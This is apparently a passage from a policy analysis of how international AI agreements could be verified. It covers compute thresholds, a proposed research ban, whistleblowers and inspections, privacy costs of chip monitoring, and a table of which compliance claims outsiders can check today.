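Some important research needs so little computing that no system for checking chips, data centres and cloud providers could reliably detect it. For example, a single H100 could repeat the training runs in the Transformer paper in under two days. A treaty can lower its compute thresholds, but below some level it has to rely on something other than tracking chips.

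In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an international agreement that combines both approaches. According to Rahman's summary, it would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Countries would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Each of the 20,000 experiments would be at the bottom of the monitored range, and Hugging Face's usual test would be well below it. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, even if the experiments are small.

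Inspectors would need human sources to enforce such a ban. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and people can explain what an experiment was for. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against a determined state. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie convincingly.

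Automated research could weaken this approach. If agents design and run most of the experiments, a company needs fewer people who know what is happening. The agents would leave instructions and logs, but inspectors would still have to find them and confirm that they were complete.

A large programme would still be difficult to hide. The 20,000 experiments need about 18,000 chips, or more than 1,100 sites of 16 H100s each, and someone has to buy and maintain them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspecting one site could reveal its links to the others. A small team with a good idea and only a few chips would be harder to detect.

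A research ban also has drawbacks that a limit on large clusters mostly avoids. It could affect university researchers who will never train a powerful model, and officials would have to decide which ideas are dangerous before anyone knows how well they work. Supporters of a ban can reply that compute limits become less useful if researchers keep finding more efficient methods. This is reasonable if the aim is to halt progress completely, but a country that only wants to slow its largest companies could monitor their clusters and leave small-scale research alone.

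### Privacy and trade secrets

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose confidential information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They want to limit verification to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, use methods that keep data confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The size limit protects small laboratories and most universities. A cluster that runs 20,000 experiments a year could still be subject to verification if inspectors applied the limit to the whole cluster.

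Methods that record only physical signals are less intrusive than opening a company's files. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their readings contain no code, training data or model parameters. Detailed measurements can still reveal secrets, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the design and parameters of neural networks from such signals. Inspectors may be able to reduce this risk by recording less, since the classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements.

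Taps capture much more sensitive data, including customers' conversations. The draft system keeps the original data inside the company and lets both sides check everything that leaves. The company would still have to install equipment that its rival helped to design, next to its most valuable models. This might be acceptable under a treaty between powerful states that distrust each other, but it is a lot to ask for a quarterly statistic about experiments, which a trusted auditor could get from the company's records.

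### Which claims an outsider can check today

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| The company has no more than a given number of chips | Sales and cloud records, inspections, a chip register | Partly available; a full register is near-term |
| There is no undeclared large run in a known data centre | A power meter outside the building's control | Works in simulation |
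| These chips are serving customers and not training | Current probes or protected chip readings | Accurate in small tests; needs added probes or new protections |
| A sampled job was what the company says | Network taps and re-running | Designs exist, but no complete system |
| A chip has performed no more than a given number of operations | A tamper-resistant meter in the chip | Needs years of development and new chips |
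| Agents started a given share of the experiments | Sampled instructions and job records | No physical signal is enough by itself |

An outsider could estimate the maximum number of chips a company has for research by subtracting those that serve customers from the total. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips and inspectors confirm that 60,000 are serving customers. At most 40,000 are then available for experiments, final training runs and research agents, a limit the inspectors can set without identifying any experiments. The count of 60,000 could be wrong, because a chip answering a customer looks much like one running the company's own research agent. Customer payments and outgoing traffic could help to tell them apart. If 5,000 of the 60,000 chips were really running research agents, the limit would be 45,000.
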